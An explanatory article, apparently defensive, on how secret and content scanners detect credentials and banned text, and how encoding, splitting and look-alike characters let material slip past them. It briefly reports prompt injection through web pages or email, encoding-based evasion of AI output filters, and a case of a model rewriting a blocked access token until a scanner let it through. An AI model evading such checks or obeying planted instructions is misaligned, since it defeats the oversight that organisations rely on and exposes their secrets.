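# How secrets and forbidden content get past pattern-based scanners

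## What scanners protect and how information can leave

A pattern-based scanner flags parts of a text by their form. It may search for fixed strings, match regular expressions (formulas that each describe a class of strings), score how random a string looks, or check for fingerprints computed from protected documents. Organisations use these scanners to keep passwords out of published code and confidential files out of outgoing mail. They also use them with AI models to block text that a policy bans.

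Most problems with scanners arise because the program compares characters, while its owner usually cares about outcomes, such as whether a stranger can now log in or a competitor has learned of a plan.

### A token and a merger

Suppose a company called Alder Paper wants to keep two things out of all outgoing text. One is an access token, a string of forty random letters and digits that a program gives the customer database in place of a password. The other is the date 3 June 2027, when Alder will merge with a rival. Until then, only the board and the lawyers are supposed to know about the merger.

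Both are secrets, meaning information that grants access or must stay confidential, but writing a rule to detect one is very different from writing a rule to detect the other. The token works only if the recipient can recover all forty characters in the right order. It can't be paraphrased, because a description of it either lets the reader write out the characters or reveals nothing of value. Many issuers also give their tokens a fixed prefix and length, so one rule can catch tokens that its author has never seen.

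The date has no fixed form. "We merge on 3 June" reveals it, but so do "the two firms become one on the first Thursday in June" and a remark to a printer about when the old letterhead stops being valid. A rule that blocks "3 June" would miss the remark about the letterhead and stop an invitation to a summer party that day. The rule also reveals the plan to whoever maintains the blocklist. Shu and Yao address the same kind of exposure in network scanners in *Data Leak Detection As a Service*. The simplest design keeps a plain copy of the sensitive data at the point of inspection, so they proposed giving the scanner's operator only digests, short values computed from the data that are hard to turn back into it.

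Repair differs too. Alder can cancel a leaked token and issue a new one in minutes. It cannot make a competitor forget a date.

Many secrets fall between the two. *SoK*, a survey of privacy in language models (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a password that contains the birthdate 2000-04-01. Unlike a random token, such a password can be partly revealed without being printed. A model might write that the password's owner likes to combine her birth year with a spring date, which leaves a guesser far fewer candidates to try.

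Besides these two kinds of secret, scanners look for forbidden content, which is text that a policy bans for what it says, whatever words it uses. Say Alder runs a chatbot for customers and does not want it to explain how to commit tax fraud. Such an explanation isn't Alder's secret, and the chatbot could write a new one at any time. Alder has no original on file for fingerprinting to compare against, and in that respect forbidden content is much more like the merger date than the token.

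### Where scanners sit

Scanners are commonly used to protect code repositories. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, has a feature that checks changes when a developer "pushes" (uploads) them. According to GitHub's *What is push protection?*, it covers pushes from the command line, edits and file uploads on the website, and requests from other programs. If the scanner finds a likely secret, it blocks the push and shows the reason. Blocking the secret before it enters the repository matters because the repository keeps its history, so a token stays there even after someone deletes the line.

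Scanners also check outgoing traffic, which the industry calls data loss prevention, or DLP. MITRE's *Data Loss Prevention* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and countermeasures, describes tools on the network that inspect outbound traffic, tools on individual computers that stop people from copying or printing sensitive data, and tools that watch cloud storage. Alder's mail server could run a DLP tool. Encryption limits what such a tool can do. *Fast Detection of Transformed Data Leaks*, by Shu, Zhang and colleagues, assumes a "supervised" channel, which is either unencrypted or one where some authority can decrypt the traffic and inspect it. Speed is also a constraint, because a scan of traffic has to finish before the message goes out, while a scan of stored files can take all night.

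Scanners also sit on the inputs and outputs of AI models. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe such a filter as a function. Let P be the set of strings that the provider permits. For any string x on its way into or out of the model,

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is some permitted replacement, such as a sentence declining to answer. The same function, with "nothing" as the replacement, describes a repository that refuses a push or a mail server that drops a message. Writing down f is easy. The hard part is deciding whether a given x belongs to P.

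### Rules about form and rules about meaning

That decision can rest on a syntactic or a semantic rule. A program can check a syntactic rule, such as a ban on any slur from a given list, by looking only at the characters of a text. A semantic rule, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts, concerns what the text means or what a reader can learn from it. Both examples come from Glukhov and colleagues.

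For Alder, "this message does not contain the token" is a syntactic rule, and "this message does not reveal when the merger happens" is a semantic one. To apply the semantic rule, a checker would need to know what the words mean and what the recipient already knows. For example, a rival who has already heard "merger" and "June" can work out the date from "It's the first Thursday", which would mean nothing to a stranger.

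Alder can always write a syntactic rule to stand in for a semantic one, and most scanners consist of such stand-ins. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a text can satisfy every syntactic rule and still be semantically forbidden, because somebody may have used a reversible transformation to make forbidden text look innocent. Syntactic rules can also catch harmless text, such as the party invitation, which breaks the "3 June" rule but reveals nothing.

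Even detecting the token is not purely a matter of syntax, because Alder wants to know whether a string grants access to something, and the characters alone can't settle that. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* acknowledges that GitHub's own patterns can establish that a value looks like a secret, but not that a program uses it as one. Random identifiers and placeholder values look the same. GitHub therefore adds a semantic check, in which a language model reads the surrounding code to see, for instance, whether the program later passes the value to a database or puts it in a login request.

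### Two ways of being wrong

A scanner can raise a false alert or miss a real leak. False alerts lower its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and missed leaks lower its recall, the share of real cases that raise an alert.

Say Alder sends 10,000 messages in a week, and 50 of them contain a live token. The scanner raises 80 alerts, of which 40 are correct. Precision is 40/80, or 50%. Recall is 40/50, or 80%, so ten messages containing live tokens go out undetected.

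Precision depends heavily on how rare leaks are. Suppose that only 5 messages contain a token the following week. The same scanner catches 4 of them and still raises about 40 false alarms on the harmless mail. Recall is still 80%, but precision has dropped to 4/44, about 9%, so the person who reads the alerts finds ten false ones for every real one. People who get alerts like that stop reading them carefully. GitHub says it added the language model because of this loss of trust. In its test, the model removed 75.76% of false alarms, against a target of 65%. At that rate, the 40 false alarms of Alder's first week would shrink to about 10, and precision would rise from 50% to 80%, provided the model removed no correct alerts.

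That proviso matters because GitHub ran the test on alerts that customers had already confirmed as false, so the results cannot show how many real secrets the new step would discard. The company reports that detection stayed strong but gives no figure. Recall is generally harder to measure than false alarms, because someone sees a false alarm, while a missed secret leaves no trace in the scanner's log. Alder would learn of the ten missed tokens only by searching the mail some other way.

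### Four sources of a leak

Some transfers of secret information are authorised. Alder's lawyers need the date, so a scanner that blocked every mention of it would stop the merger as well as any leak. Shu and Yao treat legitimate transfer as a separate case. To distinguish it from accidental leaks, they assume that authorised senders encrypt, so sensitive data in plain text must be a mistake. This assumption is convenient but looks dated, because ordinary mail and web software now encrypts accidental leaks too.

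Unauthorised disclosures happen in four ways: a person makes a mistake, a person leaks on purpose, an attacker steers an AI model into leaking, or an AI model gets information past a check without being asked to.

Scanners are meant to catch mistakes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's guide *Defining Insider Threats* gives the example of an employee who mistypes an address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. It distinguishes such accidents from negligence, where people know the policy and ignore it. Both are common in code. When GitHub tested secret scanning on its own roughly 15,000 repositories, it found more than 20,000 secrets. McDaniel (2026), in *GitGuardian Agents Analysis*, puts the number of secrets leaked on public GitHub during 2025 at 28.65 million. GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it has an interest in a large number, but such a count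 also misses any secrets that no detector recognised.

A scanner does well here for two reasons. The secret leaves in the form in which it was stored, because the person leaking it isn't thinking about the scanner. That person also wants to prevent the leak, so a developer who is told that a push contains a password will normally be glad to remove it. GitHub's design relies on this goodwill. GitHub's *About push protection*, in a version for a since-retired edition of its server software, explains that anyone who can write to a repository can by default override a block by picking a reason, such as "I'll fix it later". GitHub then logs the override and notifies the owners, and an organisation can require a reviewer's approval instead. This arrangement is sensible for honest people in a hurry but would be a poor defence against thieves.

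Scanners can miss even accidental leaks. Software sometimes changes text as it sends it. Shu and colleagues mention that the publishing program WordPress replaces every space with a plus sign when it submits a form, which prevents an exact match on a sentence. An employee who absent-mindedly tells a supplier about "the big Thursday in June" has also leaked the merger, in words that no rule contains.

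Someone who leaks data deliberately can choose its form to evade the scanner. Shu and Yao exclude this case from their system's scope because a malicious sender can encrypt the data or hide it inside something that looks ordinary, which leaves content inspection with nothing to match. Shu and colleagues likewise write that their method is "not designed for" malicious insiders, and call detecting them an open research problem. MITRE's definition of DLP covers "accidental or malicious data leaks", but several of its detailed entries cover only the detection of sensitive data that is unencrypted or travels over unencrypted protocols. Others describe controls that do not read the content at all, such as blocking USB drives. DLP can therefore stop a careless thief and block some channels for everyone, but the sources give little reason to expect that content matching will stop a thief who takes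 care to disguise the data.

Alder's 80% recall came from a week of accidental leaks, so it doesn't estimate the share of deliberate leaks that the scanner would catch. Anyone who leaks on purpose will try to evade the scanner. Against a person who knows roughly how the rules work, recall could be close to zero while the weekly report still shows 80%.

The remaining two sources involve AI models, especially agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs with its own tools, permissions, data sources and memory, so it can take actions such as editing files or filling in forms. The law firm Reed Smith describes agents this way in its summary of joint guidance that CISA (2026) released with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. An agent's permissions let it read a secret, its language model can rewrite what it reads, and its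 tools can send the result elsewhere.

An attacker who steers a model may be its user or an outsider who plants instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Either way, the attacker uses the model's access and its skill with text. Glukhov and colleagues base much of their argument on that skill. They argue that a model that can follow instructions for transforming a string can deliver forbidden content in a form that the recipient knows how to reverse. For the scanner, this is as bad as a person deliberately evading it, and possibly worse, because the attacker needs neither a job at Alder nor any skill at disguising text. In *AI Insider Threat*, McDaniel (2026) compares agents to human insiders, including those CISA calls "collusive", who work with someone outside.

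An AI agent can also leak secrets by accident, with no attacker involved. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file during a routine code review, read all the variables on the computer instead, and exposed live passwords. Nothing in the account suggests that the assistant tried to disguise them, so a scanner in the right place would have had about the same chance of catching them as if a person had leaked them by mistake.

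In unprompted evasion, an agent is pursuing an ordinary task when a scanner blocks a step, and the agent changes the text until it passes. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which one of OpenAI's models did this with an access token. Although no one involved means the company harm, the scanner faces the same problem as with a thief, because adaptation weakens it whatever the motive. A message that explains the block helps a developer fix a mistake, but it also describes the obstacle to an agent trying to finish its task.

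## How pattern-based scanners decide and what they miss

Even an undisguised token can get past a scanner. Most scanners first run a fast test to pick out candidate strings, then run further tests to discard the harmless ones. The later tests reduce false alarms, but they can't recover a secret that the first test missed.

### Patterns and nearby words

The usual starting point is a regular expression. Suppose the supplier of Alder's database puts `ald_` in front of each forty-character token. A rule for these tokens could be

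`ald_[A-Za-z0-9]{40}`

The `ald_` part matches exactly those characters, the square brackets list the characters allowed next, and the number in braces is how many of them must follow.

A regular expression can also describe where a string begins and ends. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Sensitive info types*, a page of settings for government offices, includes the rule `\bUNOFFICIAL\b`, which finds documents with that marking. Each `\b` stands for a word boundary, a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other character or the edge of the text. The rule therefore matches UNOFFICIAL but not UNOFFICIALLY.

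Many secrets have no prefix to search for. A US Social Security number has nine digits, but so do many part numbers. Microsoft's *Create and manage custom sensitive information types*, a guide to writing DLP rules, describes rules that also require supporting evidence, such as the keyword "SSN" within a set distance of the digits. The Australian rule sets this distance at 300 characters. Requiring more evidence raises the confidence level of a match and reduces false alarms.

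Nearby words can mislead scanners, though. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule for tokens from GitLab, a code-hosting service, that accepted any run of about twenty permitted characters with "gitlab" close by. The rule flagged part of a link to GitLab's own help pages because the address contained both the keyword and a long enough run of characters. Placeholders also cause false matches. For example, a rule for keys from the payment company Stripe matched a dummy key with a row of ones in place of the random part.

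### Measuring randomness

For secrets without a recognisable format, many scanners measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

In this formula, p is the fraction of the string taken up by a given character, and the sum counts each distinct character once. If the string is one letter repeated, p is 1 and log₂ 1 = 0, so H is 0 bits. If the string has sixteen characters, all different, p is 1/16 for each and log₂(1/16) = −4. Each character then contributes (1/16) × 4 = 0.25 bits, so H is 4 bits. Alder's token, with forty characters drawn at random from 62 letters and digits, would typically score about 4.8 bits.

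A scanner flags strings that score above some threshold. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, sets it at 3.5 bits. On its own, a threshold like this works badly, because the formula measures the variety of characters and ignores their order. The letters from a to p in alphabetical order score the same 4 bits as sixteen different characters in random order. Basak and colleagues give the example of "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which a popular open-source scanner called TruffleHog took for a secret. It has 23 letters, of which thirteen appear once and five appear twice, so

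H = log₂ 23 − 10/23 ≈ 4.09.

A jumble of letters and digits that looked far more like a key had a nearly equal score.

Truly random strings can also be harmless. Git, the program that keeps a repository's history, labels each commit (a saved set of changes) with forty characters from a set of sixteen. These labels typically score about 3.7 bits, and Basak and colleagues found many of them among the reported secrets. To filter them out by entropy alone, Alder would have to raise the threshold, which would let through some real keys written in the same sixteen characters.

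Ordinary passwords have the opposite problem. A string of n characters can score at most log₂ n bits, so an eight-character password can't exceed 3 bits. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag many ordinary words. A password with a low score can still protect important data. *AssetHarvester* (Basak, English and colleagues, 2024) found the password "123456", which scores about 2.6 bits, protecting a customer database at a public internet address, while a much stronger-looking password protected only a test database on a developer's own machine.

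Adding a trained classifier doesn't necessarily help with such passwords. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of code written by language models, used one to separate real secrets from placeholders among strings that regular expressions had already picked out. The classifier's two most useful clues were digits and entropy. The researchers had generated the training examples themselves, with random-looking tokens as the real secrets, so this result partly reflects their idea of what a secret looks like.

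### Known values and live credentials

Alder can search for the tokens it already holds without guessing at their format. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* describes this method, called exact data match, in which an organisation supplies a database of the values it wants to protect and the scanner searches for them.

A scanner can store fingerprints instead of a readable list, like the digests in Shu and Yao's design. Changing even one character of a value changes its fingerprint completely. The scanner computes a fingerprint for every forty-character stretch of an outgoing message and compares it with the stored ones. For a long document, it can store fingerprints of many short, overlapping passages, so a copied paragraph still matches after someone rewrites the rest of the page.

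Exact matching raises almost no false alarms on a random forty-character token, because no other text will contain it by chance. But it only catches tokens on the list, and one that a developer created this morning may not be there yet. It is also a poor fit for the merger date, because a year has only 365 days. Anyone who obtained the date's fingerprint could compute each day's fingerprint until one matched, unless Alder had mixed a secret key into the calculation.

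Once a scanner has found a candidate, it can ask the issuer whether the credential still works. GitHub's *Validity checks* explains that GitHub sends the secret to the service that issued it, usually in a request that only reads data, and marks the alert as active, inactive or unknown. An "active" result is strong evidence that the string grants access to something.

"Unknown" is a common result. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that no validity check exists for 46% of critical leaked secrets. A scanner can't verify ordinary passwords or custom tokens this way, for example. If Alder's security team handled only alerts marked "active", it would neglect all of these.

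### Language models as a second filter

GitHub's language-model step, which reads the code around a candidate, is one of several attempts to filter the matches that regular expressions produce. *Argus* (2025) uses several AI agents to discard obvious placeholders and badly formed keys, then check the surrounding text for signs that a key is only a documentation example. A well-formed private key can pass both stages and remain unresolved, because neither the key nor the surrounding text shows whether anyone uses it.

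Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, tested how well such a filter works. They took strings that 761 regular expressions had matched, added a 200-character window of code around each, and trained small language models to label them as secret or harmless. The test set held 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, and the regular expressions alone would have flagged all 3,000. The best model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, wrongly flagged 4 harmless strings and missed 37 secrets.

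The test set was half secrets, but only about 15% of the candidates in the collection that the researchers drew on were secrets. With the same error rates, the model's precision on that mix would still be above 98%, so duplicates could matter more than the balanced test. The collection holds 15,084 true secrets, but only 4,457 are distinct. A random split can put copies of the same secret into both the training and the test data, which would make the model look better than it is. On the other hand, some of the 37 misses were disagreements about labels, since the collection counted certain public keys as secrets.

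However accurate the model is, it classifies only strings that a pattern has already matched. Any secrets that the 761 patterns did not match would add to its 37 misses, but this test could not count them.

### Nine tools in 2023

Basak and colleagues compared five open-source and four commercial tools on 818 public repositories, in which researchers had labelled 97,479 candidate strings by hand. The comparison is from 2023, and one tool's rules had not changed since August 2021, so the results are history and don't rate today's products. Four of the nine show the range:

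| Tool | Alerts | Correct alerts | Precision | Recall, counting every copy | Recall, counting each secret once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,721 | 1,292 | 75% | 3% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 21,047 | 46% | 86% | 88% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 5,426 | 6% | 31% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 4,777 | under 1% | not measured | 67% |

GitHub's scanner had the highest precision of the nine. Its recall depends on whether each copy of a secret is counted separately, because the same secret often appears in several files and commits. GitHub reported 3% of all copies but found at least one copy of 36% of the distinct secrets. The paper's discussion gives GitHub's recall as 6%, which matches neither count, and the group's later paper on AssetHarvester uses 3%. If Alder wants to know which tokens to cancel, 36% is more useful because one alert per token is enough, while 3% is more relevant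 to a team trying to delete every copy.

SpectralOps found about two-thirds of the distinct secrets but raised more than 300 false alarms for each correct alert. Five of the nine tools had a precision below 7%. Loose patterns and entropy scores caused many of the false alarms. Faulty patterns, missing rules and skipped files caused the misses. One tool skipped web pages to reduce false alarms, although web pages were among the five file types with the most secrets.

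Gitleaks had an advantage in the recall comparison, where it appears to be the clear winner. According to the AssetHarvester paper, the collection's candidates were extracted with TruffleHog and Gitleaks. Secrets that both tools overlooked at that stage would therefore be missing from the total, and the other seven tools had to find what these two had already found.

### The same token in a different place

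Developers often test a scanner's rules on a few made-up secrets, nearly always placed in quotation marks after a variable name. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested whether the rules still work when the secret appears somewhere else. Mishra generated credentials from the rules, so each rule should catch its own samples, and placed them in settings files, lists, web addresses and other ordinary positions. The study mainly tested Mishra's own scanner, covering 24 of its rules.

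Across ten such contexts, the right rule caught at least 99.76% of the samples. The rate fell to 52.33% when the credential ended in one particular character. Only five of the rules allow that ending, so the lower figure comes from 600 samples for those five and doesn't apply to the other nineteen. A general entropy test caught another 23% of the 600 but reported them as less serious, and 24.5% raised no alert.

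The cause was that each of the five rules required a word boundary at the end. Neither the credential's last character nor the quotation mark after it counted as part of a word, so there was no boundary between them. Rules that required a fixed number of characters failed every time, while rules that allowed a range of lengths usually matched the credential without its last character.

These rates apply only to credentials with the awkward ending. To find how often the defect would affect a real credential, Mishra multiplied by the chance of that ending:

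P(failure) = P(awkward ending) × P(failure given that ending)

In two of the five formats, the last character is equally likely to be any of 64, and the rule always fails on one of them, so it fails on about 1.6% of credentials. In one of these two formats, the scanner then misses the credential completely, while in the other the entropy test still catches it at a lower severity. In the other three formats, the chance of failure is between about one in 400 and one in 600, and a common variety of one of them can never have an ending that causes the failure. The defect is therefore far less common in practice than the fall to 52.33% suggests.

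Even so, the example-based tests that came with the scanner had not revealed it. Mishra's first fix corrected the fault in all five rules but made two of them fail in a situation they had previously handled, and only a further test exposed the new fault.

Gitleaks had an unrelated weakness in several rules, which accepted a token only if the next character was on a short list that left out some everyday punctuation. In one common coding context, its detection rate fell to 33%. TruffleHog showed neither weakness, but it recognised only six of the ten credential types that Mishra used to compare the scanners.

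### How a test can change the ranking

Mishra then compared the three scanners on 400 generated credentials, 40 of each type. In the first version of the test, Mishra's scanner found all of them, Gitleaks found 80% and TruffleHog found 60%, differences that look decisive in a sample of 400.

Each scanner found either all forty credentials of a type or none, so the comparison effectively has ten data points, one for each type. Mishra's scanner and TruffleHog differed on four types, and Mishra's found the credentials each time. If the two were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The other pairs differed on fewer types, and Mishra reports no significant difference in recall between any two of the scanners.

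The way Mishra built the samples also affected the scores. Gitleaks's score rose from 80% to 90% when one type of token had a realistic internal structure, because Gitleaks had correctly rejected the cruder fakes.

TruffleHog's score depended heavily on what else was in the file. Some credentials come in pairs, such as an account identifier and a secret key, and TruffleHog looks for the companion. In a separate test, it detected 67% of credentials that stood alone in a file, 83% of those with their companion, 83% of those in a realistic settings file, and all of them when Mishra put several in the same file. For one major type, adding the companion raised detection from zero to 100%. A benchmark with one isolated credential per file therefore greatly understates how well TruffleHog would do on many real projects.

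GitHub also relies on companions for certain pairs of values. Its *Secret scanning detection scope* explains that it raises an alert only if both halves are in the same file, since neither is usable alone. This reduces false alarms, but developers don't always keep related values together. In a sample of 100 database credentials, Basak, English and colleagues found seven whose server address was in a different file. A credential and its server address are a slightly different kind of pair, but the finding suggests that GitHub's requirement will sometimes cause it to miss a leak that nobody was trying to hide.

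The false alarm results depended just as much on the test data. On made-up harmless text, Mishra's scanner raised 17 false alarms, while Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised none. On 292,527 lines of real code from four projects, Mishra's scanner raised 10 alerts, Gitleaks 61 and TruffleHog 68. But one of those projects was Mishra's own and was full of fake credentials for testing, which Mishra's scanner was set to ignore. Without that project, Mishra's scanner raised 10 alerts, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

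Testers must also decide what counts as a hit. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), which describes a test of a model that detects credentials, scores the exact stretch of text flagged, or the small pieces that make it up, instead of whole lines of code. A tool that flags the right line but cuts off the end of the key would be correct if scored by line but wrong if scored by the exact text, though the difference wouldn't matter to a developer about to cancel the key.

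### Credentials added after the scan

A scanner can only find what is in the text it scans. When a company publishes a website, its build software may copy credentials from a separate store into the files that visitors' browsers download. A scan of the source code won't find these credentials because they aren't in it.

Gorijala studied this problem in one organisation, where 113 of about 2,000 web applications were sending at least one live credential to browsers. Gorijala ran nine scanners on the downloaded files and compared the results with a list of 194 credentials. SecretSifter, Gorijala's own tool, found 151 (77.8%), while the other eight each found between 2 and 71 (1.0% to 36.6%).

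Missing rules explain much of the gap. Most of the standard rule libraries had no pattern for one type of credential, which accounted for 54 of the 194. On a subset of 129 credentials, adding six rules for the most common formats in the collection raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6%. Another 37 entries were encrypted settings stored beside their decryption key. Ordinary pattern matching can't recognise these until someone decrypts them. SecretSifter has a feature for this case and found all 37.

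The build process also gives files random-looking names that resemble secrets, and it shortens variable names that would have helped identify a password. One scanner with broad patterns found 63 real credentials in this material and raised 1,402 false alarms, a precision of 4.3%.

All nine scanners missed 43 of the 194 listed credentials (22%), according to the paper's tables. The paper's headline figure is 27 because it leaves out 16 that Claude Opus 4.7 found. This language model helped compile the list, but Gorijala did not count it among the nine scanners. Even 43 may be too low, because the list would not include a credential that both the model and the human analyst overlooked.

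SecretSifter's lead over the other scanners calls for more caution than the misses do. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026), a companion paper published in November, acknowledges that Gorijala developed several of the tool's detection categories with prior knowledge of the credential types in that organisation. It also reports that, with the six added rules, the strongest of the other scanners were statistically indistinguishable from SecretSifter on unencrypted text.

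The two papers also differ on how the test was set up. Both report 71 hits for TruffleHog, but the September paper says it ran with the six extra rules, while the November paper says it ran with the default setup. The September version seems more likely, given how little TruffleHog found in the subset without those rules. If it is correct, an organisation using the default setup should expect worse results than the published ranking shows.

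### Accidents at scale

The figure McDaniel cited, 28.65 million secrets leaked on public GitHub in 2025, comes from GitGuardian's annual report. That was 34% more than the year before, but GitGuardian also counted 43% more public commits, about 1.94 billion. The rate therefore fell slightly, to about 15 secrets per thousand commits, so the record total is due more to a surge in programming than to programmers being less careful.

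AI coding tools may be changing that rate. GitGuardian, which sells scanning, found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The comparison can't show that the agent caused the difference, because the projects and programmers may also differ. GitGuardian also points out that people still decide what to accept and publish.

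The misses in the tests above happened without deliberate evasion. Nobody had disguised the tokens that Mishra's scanner missed because of their last character, and the organisation that Gorijala studied was not trying to hide its credentials from scanners. Any estimate of how many misses deliberate evasion adds must use these as its baseline.

Scanning still prevents many accidents, especially when a credential has a distinctive format and someone pastes it unchanged. Mishra's rate of at least 99.76% in ordinary contexts shows how reliable a suitable rule can be. According to GitHub's page on detection scope, it blocks pushes only for the most identifiable patterns, those with the fewest false alarms, so that contributors will trust a block. If a very large push takes too long to scan, GitHub lets it through and raises any alerts afterwards. According to Microsoft's *What is secret scanning?*,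 the protection is on by default for public projects, so it also helps developers who have never thought about leaks.

Catching a secret before publication is much better than finding it later, because many owners never cancel a leaked credential. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the leaked credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

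## Encoding and splitting a string

A rule such as `ald_[A-Za-z0-9]{40}` matches the token as its issuer wrote it. Software often changes the token's form for harmless reasons, usually by encoding it. An encoding represents the same data in a different form and can be reversed without a secret key. Anyone who recognises the encoding can recover the token and use it to open Alder's customer database.

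Encryption is also reversible, but only with the key. If Alder mails out an encrypted token and keeps the key, the recipient learns nothing useful. Hashing, which produces the fingerprints described earlier, can't be reversed, so a recipient can only test guesses at the original.

Encryption protects a secret only if the recipient can't recover it. Gorijala found 37 encrypted settings in web applications that were stored alongside their decryption key, so the encryption was no better than an encoding. Gorijala considers this worse than plain text, because an attacker can use the key to decrypt the setting at once, while a human reviewer sees only a meaningless blob.

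### From "Man" to "TWFu"

Base64 encodes any data as letters, digits and a few punctuation marks so that it can pass through systems built for plain text. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the standard version.

A computer stores "Man" as three eight-bit bytes, or 24 bits. Base64 divides these into four groups of six bits, treats each group as a number from 0 to 63, and replaces it with a character from a fixed table. Capital letters stand for 0 to 25, lower-case letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, and "+" and "/" for 62 and 63.

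```
Text         M        a        n
Eight bits   01001101 01100001 01101110
Six bits     010011 010110 000101 101110
Number       19     22     5      46
Base64       T      W      F      u
```

Both rows contain the same bits, grouped differently. But a rule that searches for "Man" compares characters, and "TWFu" contains no M, a or n. Encoding hides Alder's token in the same way. With its prefix, the token has 44 characters, which base64 turns into 60. The rule requires an underscore, which the standard base64 alphabet doesn't include, so it can't match the encoded token.

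Adding a rule for "TWFu" would be a poor fix, because base64 encodes three bytes at a time and the result depends on where a word starts within a group of three. For example, "a Man" becomes "YSBNYW4=", which doesn't contain "TWFu". A rule can work for a prefix that always comes at the start of the encoded data. Gorijala's encrypted settings all begin with the same bytes, so their base64 forms share an opening that a rule can search for. Gorijala gave four of the other scanners such a rule, yet the results show them catching none of the 37, which is hard to explain if the rule worked.

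People often encode secrets without meaning to hide them. Josefsson describes a user who posts a record of a network exchange to illustrate an unrelated problem, unaware that the gibberish in it decodes to a password. Mondoo's *Decoding and Validating Secrets*, a manual for a commercial scanner, explains that developers often commit secrets inside an encoded block of settings.

GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret*, which documents one detector for encoded text, reports 70 finds per million commits. GitGuardian's count of all secrets in 2025 is equivalent to about 15,000 per million commits, so encoded secrets would be roughly half a percent of the total. This estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different commits, and low because the detector covers only secrets with no identifiable issuer. Even so, encoded secrets seem to be a small share of accidental leaks.

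### Recognise, decode, match again

The usual defence is canonicalisation, which means converting text to one standard form before matching. For base64, the scanner has to find text that could be encoded, decode it, and run its ordinary rules on the result.

A scanner that decodes strings first has to guess which ones are encoded. The code of CredSweeper, an open-source scanner, checks whether some data "MAY be base64 encoded", tries to decode it, and returns nothing if that fails. GitGuardian's detector looks for a long run of base64 characters and for signs of a keyword such as "token" or "secret" before it does the full analysis. It then applies the same tests to the decoded text as to plain text, including the entropy score and the name of the variable. If it would miss a weak password in plain text, it will therefore also miss the encoded version.

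In February 2025, GitHub began detecting the base64 forms of four kinds of its own tokens. That November, it added about twenty types of credential from other companies, including Amazon, Google and Anthropic (*Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more*, 2025). Push protection blocks these encoded forms by default. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 361 patterns from service providers. Only some have base64 support, though GitHub says it is adding more. Neither the February nor the November announcement gives a detection rate, so it is unclear how many encoded tokens of the supported types still get through.

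Canonicalisation also depends on the scanner and the recipient decoding text in the same way. Encoding the single letter "M" takes two base64 characters, which hold twelve bits, although the letter needs only eight. Josefsson's standard requires the four spare bits to be zero, but a decoder that ignores them would accept sixteen different strings as "M". The standard also requires decoders to reject characters outside the base64 alphabet, whereas the format used by mail programs requires decoders to skip them. A scanner that is stricter than the recipient's software will fail to decode text that the recipient can read.

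### Look-alike letters

A banned word can also get past a scanner when its characters are encoded differently. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, sometimes allows two ways of writing the same thing. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, but a simple string comparison treats them as different. Unicode normalisation converts both to the same sequence. A stronger version also replaces variants, such as the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting, with ordinary letters.

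Normalisation doesn't merge letters from different alphabets, even when they look the same. Replacing the Cyrillic "а" with the Latin "a", for example, would corrupt Russian text. To catch these lookalikes, a scanner can use the Unicode Consortium's table of confusable characters to reduce both the banned word and the incoming text to a "skeleton" and compare the two. The message itself stays unchanged.

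Skeletons also create false matches. The table turns "m" into "rn" because the two look alike in many typefaces, so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton. A scanner with one of these words on its blocklist would also catch the other unless it made a further check.

### What decoding costs

Adding decoders won't let a scanner catch every encoded string. Keyhog, a small open-source scanner, already uses fourteen, but each decoder reverses one known representation, and two people who want to communicate can agree on another. A later section examines an impossibility theorem that Glukhov and colleagues base on this freedom to choose an encoding. Accidental leaks are easier to handle because the encoding usually comes from ordinary software and follows a published standard.

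Encodings can also be nested, for instance when a program encodes a settings file that already contains an encoded password. Gitleaks' *decoder.go* decodes text in place and prepares the result for another pass. Debian's *decoder_test.go*, a test file for the same program, repeats these passes until nothing is left to decode.

With base64 alone, repetition is cheap. Each pass shrinks the text to three-quarters of its length, so even an unlimited number of passes would process at most

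1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + … = 4

times the original amount. The number of decoders matters more. If all fourteen applied to every piece of text, the first round would produce 14 versions, the second 196 and the third 2,744. Most decoders reject most text, so real scanners do far less work than this. Compressed files are another danger, because a small one can expand enormously. Keyhog therefore limits the number of decoded pieces, their total size and the time spent on them. Mondoo leaves decoding off unless the user asks for it. Limits like these keep a scanner running, at the price of leaving some text undecoded.

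More decoding also means more chance matches. Any eight-letter word is valid base64, so "elephant" decodes to six bytes of gibberish. A scanner can throw away results that aren't readable text, but some gibberish passes. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable characters in the basic set, so the chance that six random bytes are all printable is

(95/256)⁶ ≈ 0.0026,

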